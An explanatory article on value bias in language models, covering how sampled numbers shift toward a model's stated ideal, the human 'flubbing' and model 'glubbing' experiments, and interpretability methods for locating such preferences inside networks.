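# Value bias when language models choose among options, and where it arises in the network

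## What value bias is and how a network picks an option

Value bias is the tendency of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to shift their choice among many options away from the statistically typical one and towards the one they treat as better.

A model might say that the average person watches 3 hours of television a day and, in a fresh conversation, that 1 hour would be ideal. If it is then asked how many hours a person watches in a day, with neither "average" nor "ideal" in the question, an answer near 3 would be natural, because nothing in the question concerns health or good habits. A model with value bias would instead give a lower but still believable answer, such as 2.5, which is closer to the ideal. These figures are invented, but the three questions follow the wording in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024).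 The paper proposes that a model's pick combines a descriptive component (how common each option is) with a prescriptive component (what counts as ideal).

A shift of half an hour of television hardly matters, but this kind of shift matters more when someone treats a model's picks as unbiased samples of real-world data, for instance to fill a gap in a hospital's planning figures.

### Three meanings of "value"

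"Value" can mean a number, as in "the variable has the value 2.5". It can also mean how good or bad an option is, or a broad principle by which people order their lives, such as security or benevolence.

Value bias is a model's tendency to favour options it rates as better. A model that kept answering 7 when asked for a random digit would show value bias only if it also rated 7 as better than the other digits. Likewise, a model might rank security above adventure in a questionnaire without that ranking affecting the number of hours it gives when asked about television. "Better" here means better according to the model's own answers about what is ideal, which, as Sivaprasad and colleagues stress, need not match what people consider ideal.

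Engineers also use "value" for a vector inside the network's attention heads, which the next part describes. That usage has no connection with worth.

### From a prompt to a pick

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then selects one token according to those scores, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An answer like "2.5" may be split into three tokens, which takes three runs.

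Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token that every layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads, many of them side by side, carry information from one token position to another. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the contents of each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the arithmetic roughly like this, leaving out a rescaling step:

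stream after layer = stream before layer + attention output + MLP output

Each part adds to the stream, so the final state is a sum of contributions. Researchers can therefore ask how much a given layer or head contributed to a pick.

An attention head computes three vectors at each token: a query, a key and a "value" vector. The head weights the current token and each earlier one by how well its key matches the current token's query, then adds the weighted mix of their "value" vectors to the stream. Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the keys and "value" vectors already computed stay the same as the answer grows, and software stores them in the KV cache. Attention to these stored vectors carries whatever the network computed at the word "TV" to the answer. It also carries the effect of any change an experimenter makes to the network's state at an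 earlier word.

At the last token, the network converts the final state of the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a vocabulary of only four words, each of which might continue "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

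Software could always take the top token, which is greedy decoding, but usually it draws at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between options and a high one flattens them:

| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
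|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 32% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 44% | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| 10 | 27% | 26% | 24% | 23% |

Lowering the sampling temperature can shift a model's picks in a way that looks like value bias. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 2, 3, 4 and 9 hours of television. At temperature 1, its picks average 3.4 hours. At temperature 0.5, the probability of picking 9 falls to about 3% and the average falls to 2.8 hours. The average is now healthier, but only because a lower temperature favors the likeliest options. A shift therefore counts as value bias only if the shape of the distribution cannot explain it.

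When only two options compete, a single number describes the contest. The logit margin is the difference between the two options' logits, and the probability of the first option, ignoring every other token, is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

At temperature 1, a margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 about 73% and a margin of 2 about 88%. The curve flattens towards the ends, so going from 4 to 5 only raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.3%. Measuring the margin can therefore reveal a shift that would hardly show up in a count of choices.

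Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, use this measure for a game in which a model picks a digit. For each digit, they first pool the logits of the tokens with and without a leading space. Because the measure compares only two options, a reader can't tell from a 73% preference for "2" over "3" how often the model would give some other answer.

### What training adds

Training sets the numbers used in these computations, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Instruction tuning continues the same kind of prediction on requests paired with suitable responses. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same request, where a labeler, usually a person, has marked the better one, and raises the probability of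 answers like it. "Instruction-tuned" usually describes a model that has gone through both later stages. Value bias could enter at any stage. Web text contains a lot of advice about how much television is good for people, and preference training rewards answers people like. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is the obvious way to start separating these explanations.

### Open ranges and listed options

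The television question has an open range, meaning the network has to generate a number without any candidates in the prompt. In a listed choice, the prompt includes the options. For example, Jurafsky and Martin give a template that asks whether a review is positive or negative, lists (P) and (N) as the options, and ends with an open bracket, so the next token will almost certainly be one of the two letters.

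A choice from a list is much easier to measure than an answer from an open range. With a list, one run of the network gives one margin between the options at a single token. With an open range, the probability spreads over dozens of possible answers, some of them several tokens long, so researchers usually sample many answers and compare their mean with the average that the model reports.

The tasks also differ in kind. Choosing from a list requires some comparison of options already in the prompt. Sivaprasad and colleagues study open ranges because no agent can weigh every member of a vast set, so some shortcut has to determine which options it considers. Most of the evidence for value bias in the strict sense comes from open ranges, while most work on network internals uses listed choices, where the margin gives researchers a definite quantity to trace. A mechanism behind a listed choice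 may not also produce the 2.5 hours of television, so a finding about one task is at best indirect evidence about the other.

### Reading a network's internal signals

To find where a preference arises, researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations that represent some property. A common method is to average the activations over prompts about good options and subtract the average over prompts about bad options. How far a new activation extends along the resulting direction measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that properties correspond to straight directions as a useful approximation that fails in some known cases.

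A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations, such as whether the option in the prompt is pleasant or unpleasant. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations at that layer contain information about the property, but the network may not use that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that this gap arises because the researcher trains the probe separately, and the network's own task plays no role in that training. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that networks also incidentally encode properties that they don't rely on for their task. So a probe could find a signal for "this option is good" in the residual stream even if something else determines the network's choice.

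A probe can also reach high accuracy for more mundane reasons. A flexible probe may memorise its examples, so careful researchers retrain it on randomly shuffled labels and check how much better it does with the real ones. Or the pleasant prompts may all contain the word "pleasure", so that the probe only has to detect that word. A second classifier that sees only the words of the prompt provides a baseline for the probe to beat. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative result as weak evidence that a property is absent, because the property may be present at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

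### Changing the signals

Interventions go further than probes, because they alter the activations while the network runs and measure what happens to the output.

Steering adds a direction to the activations, multiplied by some strength. If the margin between two options rises steadily as the strength increases, the direction can influence the choice, but this doesn't show that it represents goodness. Every output token has its own direction in the final layer, and adding the direction for "2" minus the direction for "3" raises the margin in favour of "2" by arithmetic alone. Bianco and Shiller use this to check that their measuring apparatus works. A supposed "goodness" direction that happens to overlap with this difference would move the margin whatever it represented. Swapping the labels is a sensible control, because a real goodness direction should push towards "3" when "3" stands for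 the good option. Steering with random directions of the same length is another.

Patching replaces activations with ones from a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the activations at one place with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that place carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Both prompts are English statements about where something stands, so the test does not identify the parts of the network that handle English or locations in general.

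Copying activations from a prompt that produces a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether those activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs the activations being replaced. The two tests can give different results. If a behaviour requires two components working together, restoring only one has no effect, while breaking either one removes the behaviour. If either component is enough alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and breaking one appears to have no effect.

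Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching results apply only to the prompts a researcher compares. Patching between an option that brings pleasure and one that brings pain can find the parts of the network that handle that contrast, but not parts that treat both prompts alike, even if the choice depends on them.

Ablation removes part of a network's activity to test whether the network's choice depends on it. The crudest version sets activations to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Replacing them with their average over many prompts is somewhat better. A narrower version subtracts only the component along one direction. If the preference weakens, the network was relying on something the researcher removed, but perhaps not on information about how good the options are. Removing information about the question would also change the choice. An ablation without effect is ambiguous too. Ablating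 an important head can change little, because some networks have backup heads that become active when another head fails and make up for part of the loss.

Any of these interventions can push a network into a state that it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as a common problem across many methods. The unnatural state is sometimes harmless, but in other cases it activates a pathway that is dormant in normal operation, and the output changes as the researcher predicted but for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes a dispute over how often patching succeeds through such pathways in practice. With steering, the concern grows with the strength of the push, because a large enough push along a "goodness" direction may create a preference that the network does not otherwise have.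 The evidence is better when a push within the normal range of activations changes the choice, and better still when removing the same direction weakens a preference that the network showed without intervention.

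## An invented hobby with graded hours

The idea that a pick mixes what is common with what is good comes from psychology. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers for the first number that came to mind for 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person might watch in a day. They had a five-second countdown and knew there was no correct answer. Other volunteers estimated either the average or the ideal amount. For television, the estimated average was 3.38 hours, the estimated ideal was 1.63, and the first number to come to mind was 2.87.

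The first number that came to mind was on the ideal side of the average for 29 of the 40 quantities, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Ideals had a weak effect compared with averages. In a regression on the logarithms, the coefficient was 0.18 for ideals and 0.77 for average estimates. There were also exceptions, such as the number of drinks a fraternity member has in a weekend. People estimated the average at 11 and the ideal at under 7, but the first number that came to mind averaged nearly 16.

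Nobody knows what distribution of television hours each volunteer had in mind, so these figures can't show how frequency and goodness combine. Bear and colleagues therefore invented a hobby, "flubbing", and controlled both factors themselves. Four hundred people paged through the weekly flubbing minutes of 100 fictional people, each with a health grade from A+ to D-. Some participants read that doctors recommend flubbing as much as possible, others that anything beyond a few minutes a week carries serious risks. The researchers then asked, without warning, for the first number of minutes that came to mind. Answers averaged 60.47 among participants told that more was healthy and 33.78 among those told that less was.

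Bear and colleagues compared three formulas for the chance that a given number comes to mind. It could depend on frequency alone, on a weighted sum of frequency and goodness, or on their product. The product fitted best by a wide margin, although the sum had two more adjustable parameters. Under a sum, a number could come to mind merely by being very healthy, while under a product it also has to be reasonably common. When more flubbing is healthy, the fitted goodness of *x* minutes is

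goodness(x) = e^(0.084 × (x − 80)) + 0.047

for anything below 80 minutes, and 1 from there up. One of the lists of minutes came from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Multiplying that curve by the goodness formula, and leaving out a small constant, gives:

| Minutes | Relative frequency | Goodness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
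| 60 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 80 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Sixty minutes beats 45 despite being less common. It also beats 80, which has the top grade but hardly ever occurs.

A follow-up with 101 people tested whether any extra information about the numbers would distort answers, or only information about goodness. Half saw health labels on the minutes. The other half saw altitude labels and were told that people flub for longer at low altitudes and enjoy it equally at every altitude. The altitude labels tracked the minutes exactly as the health labels did. First numbers averaged 34.59 with health labels and 41.16 with altitude labels. This difference supports a special role for goodness, but only weakly (p = 0.038). The altitude answers were also somewhat below that group's estimate of the average, 45.06, but a group of 50 is too small to tell whether that gap is real.

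Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, argue that minds work this way because it helps with decisions. A person has endless possible actions and can think about only a few, so it helps to consider by default the ones that are both likely and generally valuable. Bear and colleagues give the example of someone with a free afternoon, who won't think of taking a trip to the moon, which is too rare, or of robbing a bank, which is too bad an option.

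The human evidence is mixed. Li, Falbén and colleagues (2024) report a contrary result in the title of their paper, *Probability, but not utility, influences repeated mental simulations of risky events*. An article in the magazine Nautilus, *Why Did That Come to Mind?*, describes an experiment in which people imagined taking children who were frightened of large animals to the zoo, with time to see only one animal. Large, dangerous animals still came to mind first, and cute ones only after a moment. The researchers concluded that relevance to the category takes precedence over value. Alternatively, two kinds of value may be at work, as Morris, Phillips and colleagues argue in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*.

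### From flubbing to glubbing

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, apply the account to language models. In their theory, the descriptive component keeps a model's sample S near the average A and the prescriptive component draws it towards the ideal I, so S should fall on the same side of A as I. Both the theory and the experiment deal with sampled outputs and do not examine how the network produces them.

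The experiment first appeared in *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), by Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, and the paper's title and some details have since changed. It closely follows the flubbing study, but calls the hobby "glubbing" and measures it in hours instead of minutes. The researchers first checked whether GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time, had existing associations with the word. Given no other information, the model estimated the average at zero hours a week and graded glubbing C+, near the middle of the scale.

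Each prompt then lists 100 numbers of hours drawn from a bell curve centred on 45, each followed by a grade, as in 43:C or 63:B+. It ends with a request for a single whole number between 0 and 100. The researchers ran each version of the prompt 100 times.

The versions differ in their grading. When more hours are better, 80 hours earns an A+, 45 a C+ and anything under 25 a D-. When fewer hours are better, 23 hours or fewer earns an A+, 45 a B- and 77 a D-. In the control prompt, 45 to 49 hours earns an A, and grades fall on either side of that range. (The 2024 text describes the control as having no grades, but its appendix includes them.) The ideal number of hours therefore differs across the three versions, while the centre of the list stays the same.

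The researchers also gave the model the same kind of list and grades and asked for the average instead of a sample. This tests whether the grades distort how the network processes the list. If they do, the network might treat 100 numbers centred on 45 as if they were centred on 40, and a low sample could be a fair pick from the distorted list. If the model reports an average of 45 and still gives a sample of 37, that explanation is hard to defend.

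The samples averaged 46.7 when high was good, 36.5 when low was good and 44.95 in the control. The reported averages stayed near 45 in all three conditions. Sivaprasad and colleagues found a significant difference between the samples and the reported averages in both graded conditions (p = 0.003 when high was good and p < 0.001 when low was good), but not in the control.

People separated the two answers less clearly than the model did. In the flubbing study, their estimates of the average also shifted, to 49.48 when more flubbing was healthy and 40.77 when less was. But each person had just given a first number and may have stayed close to it, whereas the model answered the two questions in separate runs.

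Because the bell curve is symmetric, a low temperature shouldn't shift the mean. If low-temperature sampling exaggerates the likeliest answers, the picks move towards 45 from both sides. In a later set of runs at temperature zero, GPT-4's picks had a standard deviation of only 2 hours and still averaged 46.6 and 36.0. Someone drawing at random from the list would often land on 25 or 65, so GPT-4's narrowly spread "samples" look more like a best guess shifted to one side.

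### Why the shift is lopsided

The samples moved 8.5 hours down when low was good and only 1.7 hours up when high was good. The theory predicts only the direction of the shift, so the difference in size doesn't refute it. But a difference this large needs an explanation.

The wording of the prompts is one possible explanation. When high is good, the prompt recommends as much glubbing as possible. When low is good, it warns of serious health risks beyond "a few minutes every week", a phrase left over from the human study, where the list was in minutes. Here the list is in hours, so the warning, taken literally, makes every entry except a single zero dangerous, which is a much stronger push than a recommendation.

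The grades in one version aren't simply the reverse of those in the other, either. In the printed prompts, 26 of the 100 entries have some kind of A when low is good, compared with 10 when high is good, so good numbers are closer to the middle of the list in the low-is-good version. If frequency and goodness multiply, as they seem to in people, the samples should move further in that direction.

Chance may have made the shifts slightly more lopsided. The hours printed in the low-is-good prompt average 42.1, and those in the high-is-good prompt average 44.1. Measured from those averages, the shifts would be 5.6 hours down and 2.6 up, which is much less lopsided. However, the printed lists are probably only examples. GPT-4's answers varied by a couple of hours even at temperature zero, where an identical prompt should give nearly the same answer every time, so the researchers seem to have drawn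 new lists between runs.

The 2024 version gives the standard deviation of the bell curve as 10, while the human study used 15. All three printed lists have standard deviations between 14 and 15, so 15 is almost certainly right.

### Two peaks and other hobbies

Sivaprasad and colleagues also tried a list with two peaks, at 35 and 65 hours. Few people on this list glub for close to the average number of hours, so a typical pick should come from one of the peaks, and a preference for good numbers can show up as picking the better peak more often. When high hours were graded as good, the mean of the samples was again above the reported average.

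The baseline for this version is unreliable, though. The paper gives the mean of the two-peaked list as 45, but two equal peaks at 35 and 65 have a mean of 50. A mean of 45 would require two thirds of the hours to belong to the lower peak. The human study had its peaks at 35 and 75, which average 55 if they are equal. A five-hour error in the baseline could create or hide an effect that may be only a couple of hours. The model's reported average is a safer comparison than the stated mean.

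The effect doesn't depend on the word "glubbing". Sivaprasad and colleagues found similar results with ten other made-up words, including "snorpixing" and "quimplishing". They also changed what the hobby was good or bad for:

| Claimed effect of the hobby | Sample when low is good | Sample when high is good |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fitness | 38.2 | 46.4 |
| Mental well-being | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| Social skills | 40.5 | 47.9 |
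| Creativity | 40.5 | 47.9 |
| Sleep | 42.1 | 47.0 |

Reported averages were about 45 in every case. The shift is also lopsided in every row. This fits the wording explanation, since all five low-is-good prompts keep the sentence about serious health risks. The rows for social skills and creativity have identical means and standard deviations but different p-values. One of the rows is probably a copying error, so the results are better read as four variations than five.

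### Other models

The researchers repeated the basic experiment on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, and on open models from Meta (Llama) and the French company Mistral (Mistral and Mixtral). Reported averages all fell between 44.5 and 45.3. The mean samples were:

| Model | Low is good | Control | High is good | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, temperature 0 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 46.6 | 10.6 |
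| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 | 11.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 | 9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 | 7.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 | 7.3 |

The two Mistral models don't behave as the theory predicts. When low was good, their samples moved slightly up, away from the ideal, and for Mixtral that shift was statistically significant. Sivaprasad and colleagues report that most of these tests were significant, but a significant shift in the wrong direction is evidence against the theory. Llama 2's upward shift was in the right direction but not significant.

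The models look more alike in the last column. In all six, the samples were 7 to 11 hours higher when high was good than when low was good. The grading may have a similar effect in every model, while something else in the prompts pushes the samples of the GPT and Llama models down and those of the Mistral models up. The cause might be the mention of health risks in one family and of "longer periods" in the other, but these runs can't confirm that. Each low-is-good prompt also differs from its high-is-good counterpart in both grades and wording, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the grades.

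The results help explain how such an effect can arise, but these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to its size in the models people use in late 2026.

### Does the prompt ask for a good number?

A sceptic could say that the experiment shows only cooperation. The prompt mentions doctors, health and a hundred grades, and people don't normally put such details in a question unless they matter to the answer. A helpful reader might well conclude that the questioner wants a sensible amount of glubbing. The later version of the paper makes this hint look weaker than it was, because the sample prompt in its main text omits the sentences about health, which appear only in the appendix. In a summary of the work, Sivaprasad and colleagues correctly point out that they never asked the model to optimise for grades, but a hint can affect the answer without an instruction.

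Two controls address this, but only weakly. When the researchers assigned the grades at random, the samples didn't shift significantly in either direction, so having letter grades in the prompt isn't enough to move them. But the sceptic would expect the same result, because a cooperative model would have no consistently good number to pick. In the control prompt, the samples stayed in line with the average, but the best grades there go to the middle of the list, so a model that picks a good number would also answer about 45.

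The altitude labels from the flubbing study would make a sharper test, because they keep the link between label and number and remove only the suggestion of good or bad. Random grades break that link, so the glubbing controls can't rule out that a model leans towards entries marked A for some reason unrelated to goodness, such as A being the first letter of the alphabet.

The small size of the upward shift is better evidence against the sceptic. A model that took the prompt as a request for a healthy number could have answered 80, or at least 65, where the A grades begin. GPT-4's average sample of 46.7 is still in the C+ band, the same as 45, so the shift fails as an attempt to find a healthy amount of glubbing. The downward shift looks a bit more like such an attempt, since it goes from a B- to a B+, but it still doesn't reach the A grades.

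The wording of the final question also matters. The 2024 prompt asked for the first number that comes to mind, which encourages a loose answer, while the full prompts in the later version ask for a sample number to represent glubbing hours. Sivaprasad and colleagues tried ten wordings. The samples averaged between 46.3 and 47.8 when high was good, and between 39.1 and 43.6 when low was good. One wording told the model to make sure the sample followed the distribution. That instruction should have corrected the model if it had simply mistaken the request for a health question, but the samples were still 2.8 hours above the reported average when high was good and 2.1 hours below it when low was good.

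In the same table, asking for "a representative number" gave 39.1 when low was good, and asking for "one representative number" gave 43.3. The original wording gave 40.3 here and 36.5 in the main experiment. The downward shift in GPT-4 is real, but its size varies with small changes in wording and between experiments that use the same wording, and 8.5 hours is towards the top of the range.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias by adding a warning to a prompt that asked for a number illustrative of the distribution. The warning said not to go higher than likely samples, or not to go lower, depending on the grading. When high was good, the gap between the sample and the reported average was 2.5 hours with the warning and 2.3 without. When low was good, the gap was 4.3 hours with the warning and 1.8 without. The warning clearly didn't help, but the samples vary too much with small changes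 in wording to prove that it made the bias worse.

Using a model as a critic worked no better, because it would approve the samples it was supposed to catch. The critic's scores tended to rise with the sampled number when high was good (correlation 0.22) and to fall as the number rose when low was good (−0.65). A version meant to be unbiased still favoured high numbers when high was good (0.45).

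The simple objection, that the model answers a question about health instead of the one in the prompt, seems wrong for GPT-4. The model reports the average correctly from the same kind of prompt, chooses numbers with mediocre grades, and still leans towards the ideal when explicitly asked to follow the distribution. A milder objection remains because the values all came from the prompt, and the model may give weight to any information a user includes. People in the flubbing study saw the same hints, so the parallel with human sampling has this weakness on both sides. Glubbing shows that an ideal the model has just been given can shift its pick. Testing whether a model also applies ideals of its own requires a question without grades or doctors, such as the bare one about television.

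## Five hundred everyday quantities and patients' recovery times

To find out whether models also apply ideals of their own, Sivaprasad and colleagues asked them about 500 real quantities, without grades or doctors. The quantities cover ten areas of life, including health, school, money and travel. Some, such as hours of television, come from the human study. Others are new, such as the number of graffiti incidents a city reports in a month or trees a person plants in a year. All the evidence comes from answers to open-range questions, so it concerns what models pick, not how their networks arrive at the pick.

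### Measuring the shift

For each quantity, the model gives an average, an ideal and a sample in answer to separate questions. With these answers written as A, I and S, the shift is

alpha = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The sign is 1 if the average is above the ideal, −1 if it is below, and 0 if they are equal. Alpha is therefore positive whenever the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal.

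Suppose a model gives 3.5 hours as the average amount of television, 2 as the ideal and 2.5 as a sample. A − S is 1, and the sign is positive because the average is above the ideal, so alpha is 1 hour. For exercise, the ideal is usually above the average. People in the human study put the average at 4 hours a week and the ideal at 5.58, and the first number that came to mind was 6.33. A − S is −2.33 and the sign is negative, so alpha is again positive, at 2.33 hours.

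Hours can't be compared with calories, so Sivaprasad and colleagues also use a normalised alpha:

normalised alpha = alpha / |A − I|

A value of 0 means the sample equals the average, and 1 means it equals the ideal. In the television example the value is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, so the sample lies two thirds of the way from the average to the ideal. For exercise it is 1.47, because the sample lies beyond the ideal.

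The normalised value is unreliable when the average and the ideal are close together. People estimated that the average person has 6.09 romantic partners in a lifetime and that 5.77 would be ideal. The first number that came to mind was 8.06, which is only about two above the average, but its normalised value is −6.2.

### How often the sample leans towards the ideal

GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of its average for 304 of 444 quantities, or 68%. If each side were equally likely, the expected count would be 222, and a count above 243 would be rare. For the other 56 quantities, GPT-4 probably gave the same number for the average and the ideal, so there was no ideal side. For example, when asked how many books a person reads in a year, it gave 12 for both.

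The researchers tested 15 models in all, both base models and instruction-tuned ones. These results cover the main comparisons (7B and 70B stand for 7 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network):

| Model | Training | Share of samples on the ideal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | instruction-tuned | 0.685 |
| Llama 3 70B | instruction-tuned | 0.777 |
| Llama 3 70B | base | 0.726 |
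| Llama 2 7B | base | 0.539 (not significant) |

In their summary, Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the pull towards the ideal grows with model size and with instruction tuning. The evidence for tuning is modest. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B differ by 5 percentage points, or about 23 quantities if both answered 444, and a gap that small could be partly luck. The base model already scores 0.726, so most of the lean is there before any instruction tuning, and preference training can't be the whole explanation.

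The evidence on size is harder to interpret because Llama 3 70B is newer than Llama 2 7B as well as ten times larger. A small base model may also answer direct questions so erratically that a real bias goes undetected. GPT-4, which is instruction-tuned and presumably has more than 70 billion parameters, scored below the Llama 3 base model. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so any trend with size may not extend to current ones.

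The share on the ideal side also measures how consistently a model's samples shift toward the ideal, not how far. A television sample of 3.4 hours counts as much as one of 2 hours, so a model with tiny but regular shifts would score higher than one with large, irregular shifts.

Using 50% as the baseline is also a problem. If the average, the ideal and the sample were all random draws from the same distribution, each would be the middle value a third of the time. The sample and the ideal are on the same side of the average whenever the average isn't in the middle, so pure noise would score 67%. This matters mainly for quantities where the average and the ideal are close. If GPT-4 puts the average number of phone checks at 80 a day and the ideal at 30, a little noise in either won't change which is larger. Llama 2 7B's low score also suggests that noise doesn't automatically produce a high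 score. But for GPT-4 the true baseline is probably somewhat above 50%, which makes 68% weaker evidence than the significance test implies.

### Skewed quantities

A more serious problem is that many everyday quantities have a long upper tail. Most people tell a few lies a week, but some tell dozens, which pulls the mean above the typical amount. For many of these quantities, the ideal is also below the mean. A model could therefore sample faithfully, with no regard for what is good, and most of its samples would still fall on the same side of the mean as the ideal.

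Suppose the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, with a median of 5 for the quantity itself and a standard deviation of 0.8 for the logarithm. The mean is

5 × e^(0.8² / 2) = 6.9

and 66% of draws lie below it. That is close to GPT-4's 68%.

Some ideals are high, however. Among the 40 quantities from the human study, GPT-4 put the ideal below the average for 28, above it for 5 and level with it for 7. If all of them were as skewed as the example, faithful draws would land on the ideal side about 61% of the time. Skew makes that outcome less likely when the ideal is high. The 500 quantities include many with high ideals, such as daily steps and trees planted.

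The objection is weaker still because Sivaprasad and colleagues averaged ten runs for each question. Averages of ten faithful draws are much less skewed than single draws, and in the example only about 57% of the averages would fall below the mean.

The objection applies again if the model returns its most common answer instead of sampling faithfully. The example distribution peaks at 2.6, so such a model would answer 2.6 in all ten runs, and the average would also be 2.6, far below the distribution's mean. For every skewed quantity with a low ideal, its answers would fall on the same side of the mean as the ideal, even though the model used no notion of an ideal.

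Some evidence suggests that models behave somewhat like this. GPT-4's glubbing samples at temperature zero were far more tightly bunched than the list they were meant to represent. *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring*, a news article in The Decoder, describes research that traces repetitive answers to the people who rate them. In a dataset of 6,874 pairs of responses, raters tended to prefer the answer that base models considered likelier, and training on such ratings makes models' answers less varied. The article's example is a model that keeps telling the same joke, so it is only indirect evidence about numbers. But the same effect could also explain the two Llama 3 results. If tuning makes a model stick more closely to its most common answer, the share of its answers on the ideal side could rise with no change in how much ideals affect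 it.

Quantities whose ideal is above the average can separate the two explanations. If a few people read a hundred books a year, the most common number of books is below the mean. A model that returns the most common number would then move away from the ideal, while value bias would push the sample up. The human data are consistent with value bias. People put the ideal above the average for 7 of the 40 quantities, and for 6 of those 7 the first number that came to mind was also above the average. Splitting the 500 quantities the same way would give much better evidence about models than the overall count.

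Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of skew from that of the ideal. They invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar" and showed 302 people pictures of 100 stagnars, one second each, with a grade for how well each one worked. Some people saw mostly short stagnars with a few long ones, and others saw the reverse. The ideal length was chosen at random for each person, so it was not systematically related to the direction of the skew. Participants then adjusted a slider to make a normal stagnar, and 73% of their settings were on the ideal side of the average. Those asked to make an average stagnar did not shift towards the ideal and, if anything, shifted slightly away from it. Asking for a normal example isn't the same as asking for a sample, but this design would suit language models well.

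### A prompt that gave three for everything

In the first version of the study, from 2024, the sample question asked for the first number that comes to mind. That wording had worked for people, but GPT-4 mostly answered 3.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | "First number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories a day | 2,500 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Hours of sleep a night | 7.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Phone checks a day | 80 | 30 | 3 |
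| Minutes a doctor is late | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 500 | 0 | 3 |

At temperature zero, the model answered exactly 3 for 30 of the 40 quantities and between 2 and 4 for the rest. It evidently had reasonable figures for the averages, but it seems to have taken the request literally and produced a number that came first regardless of topic, perhaps a default of the kind people also have.

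These answers nevertheless pass the test for value bias. Seven of the 40 quantities drop out because the average equals the ideal. Of the remaining 33, the sample falls on the ideal side of the average for 23, which is 70% and statistically significant (p = 0.035). This happens because most of the averages are above 3 and most of the ideals are below the average, so a constant 3 usually falls on the ideal side. Sivaprasad and colleagues take the temperature-zero answers as further support for a prescriptive component. But the answer of 4 calories a day, on which a person would starve, has a normalised alpha of 5, which would mean that the model moved five times as far from the average as its own ideal of 2,000.

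The later study uses a different sample question, and an answer like 2.5 hours of television is at least relevant. Still, the test isn't strict if a model can pass it by always answering 3. The count of 304 out of 444 should be read alongside the sizes of the shifts, and a sample far beyond the ideal should count against the theory instead of for it.

The newer wording may have a subtler fault, which is that the sample question can read as a request for advice. In the paper's printed lists, the average question is about the hours of television "a person watches", while the ideal and sample questions are both about the hours "for a person to watch". The sample question is the ideal question with one word removed. Given a question about the number of glasses of water to drink in a day, a reader might reasonably answer with a recommended amount. The 500 quantities also include factual ones,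 such as the percentage of city residents who use public transport daily. If the shift were much larger for the "to drink" questions than for the factual ones, the phrasing would explain a good part of it.

People's answers also depend on wording. In *The Development of the “First Thing That Comes to Mind”* (2025), 397 children and 189 adults learned about a fictional tool that worked better either when longer or when shorter. In the first experiment, the adults' first-to-mind answers leaned towards the ideal, but their predictions of a random sample didn't. Children aged 6 to 9 leaned towards the ideal in both. In the second experiment, the lean disappeared at every age when the researchers described the lengths only as making the tool worse.

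That complicates the parallel between models and people. When people say what first comes to mind, they aren't trying to be representative, so leaning towards the ideal isn't a mistake. In the glubbing experiment, GPT-4 leaned towards the ideal even when the prompt asked for a sample that followed the distribution. Adults can apparently ignore the ideal when the task requires it, but GPT-4 was less able to.

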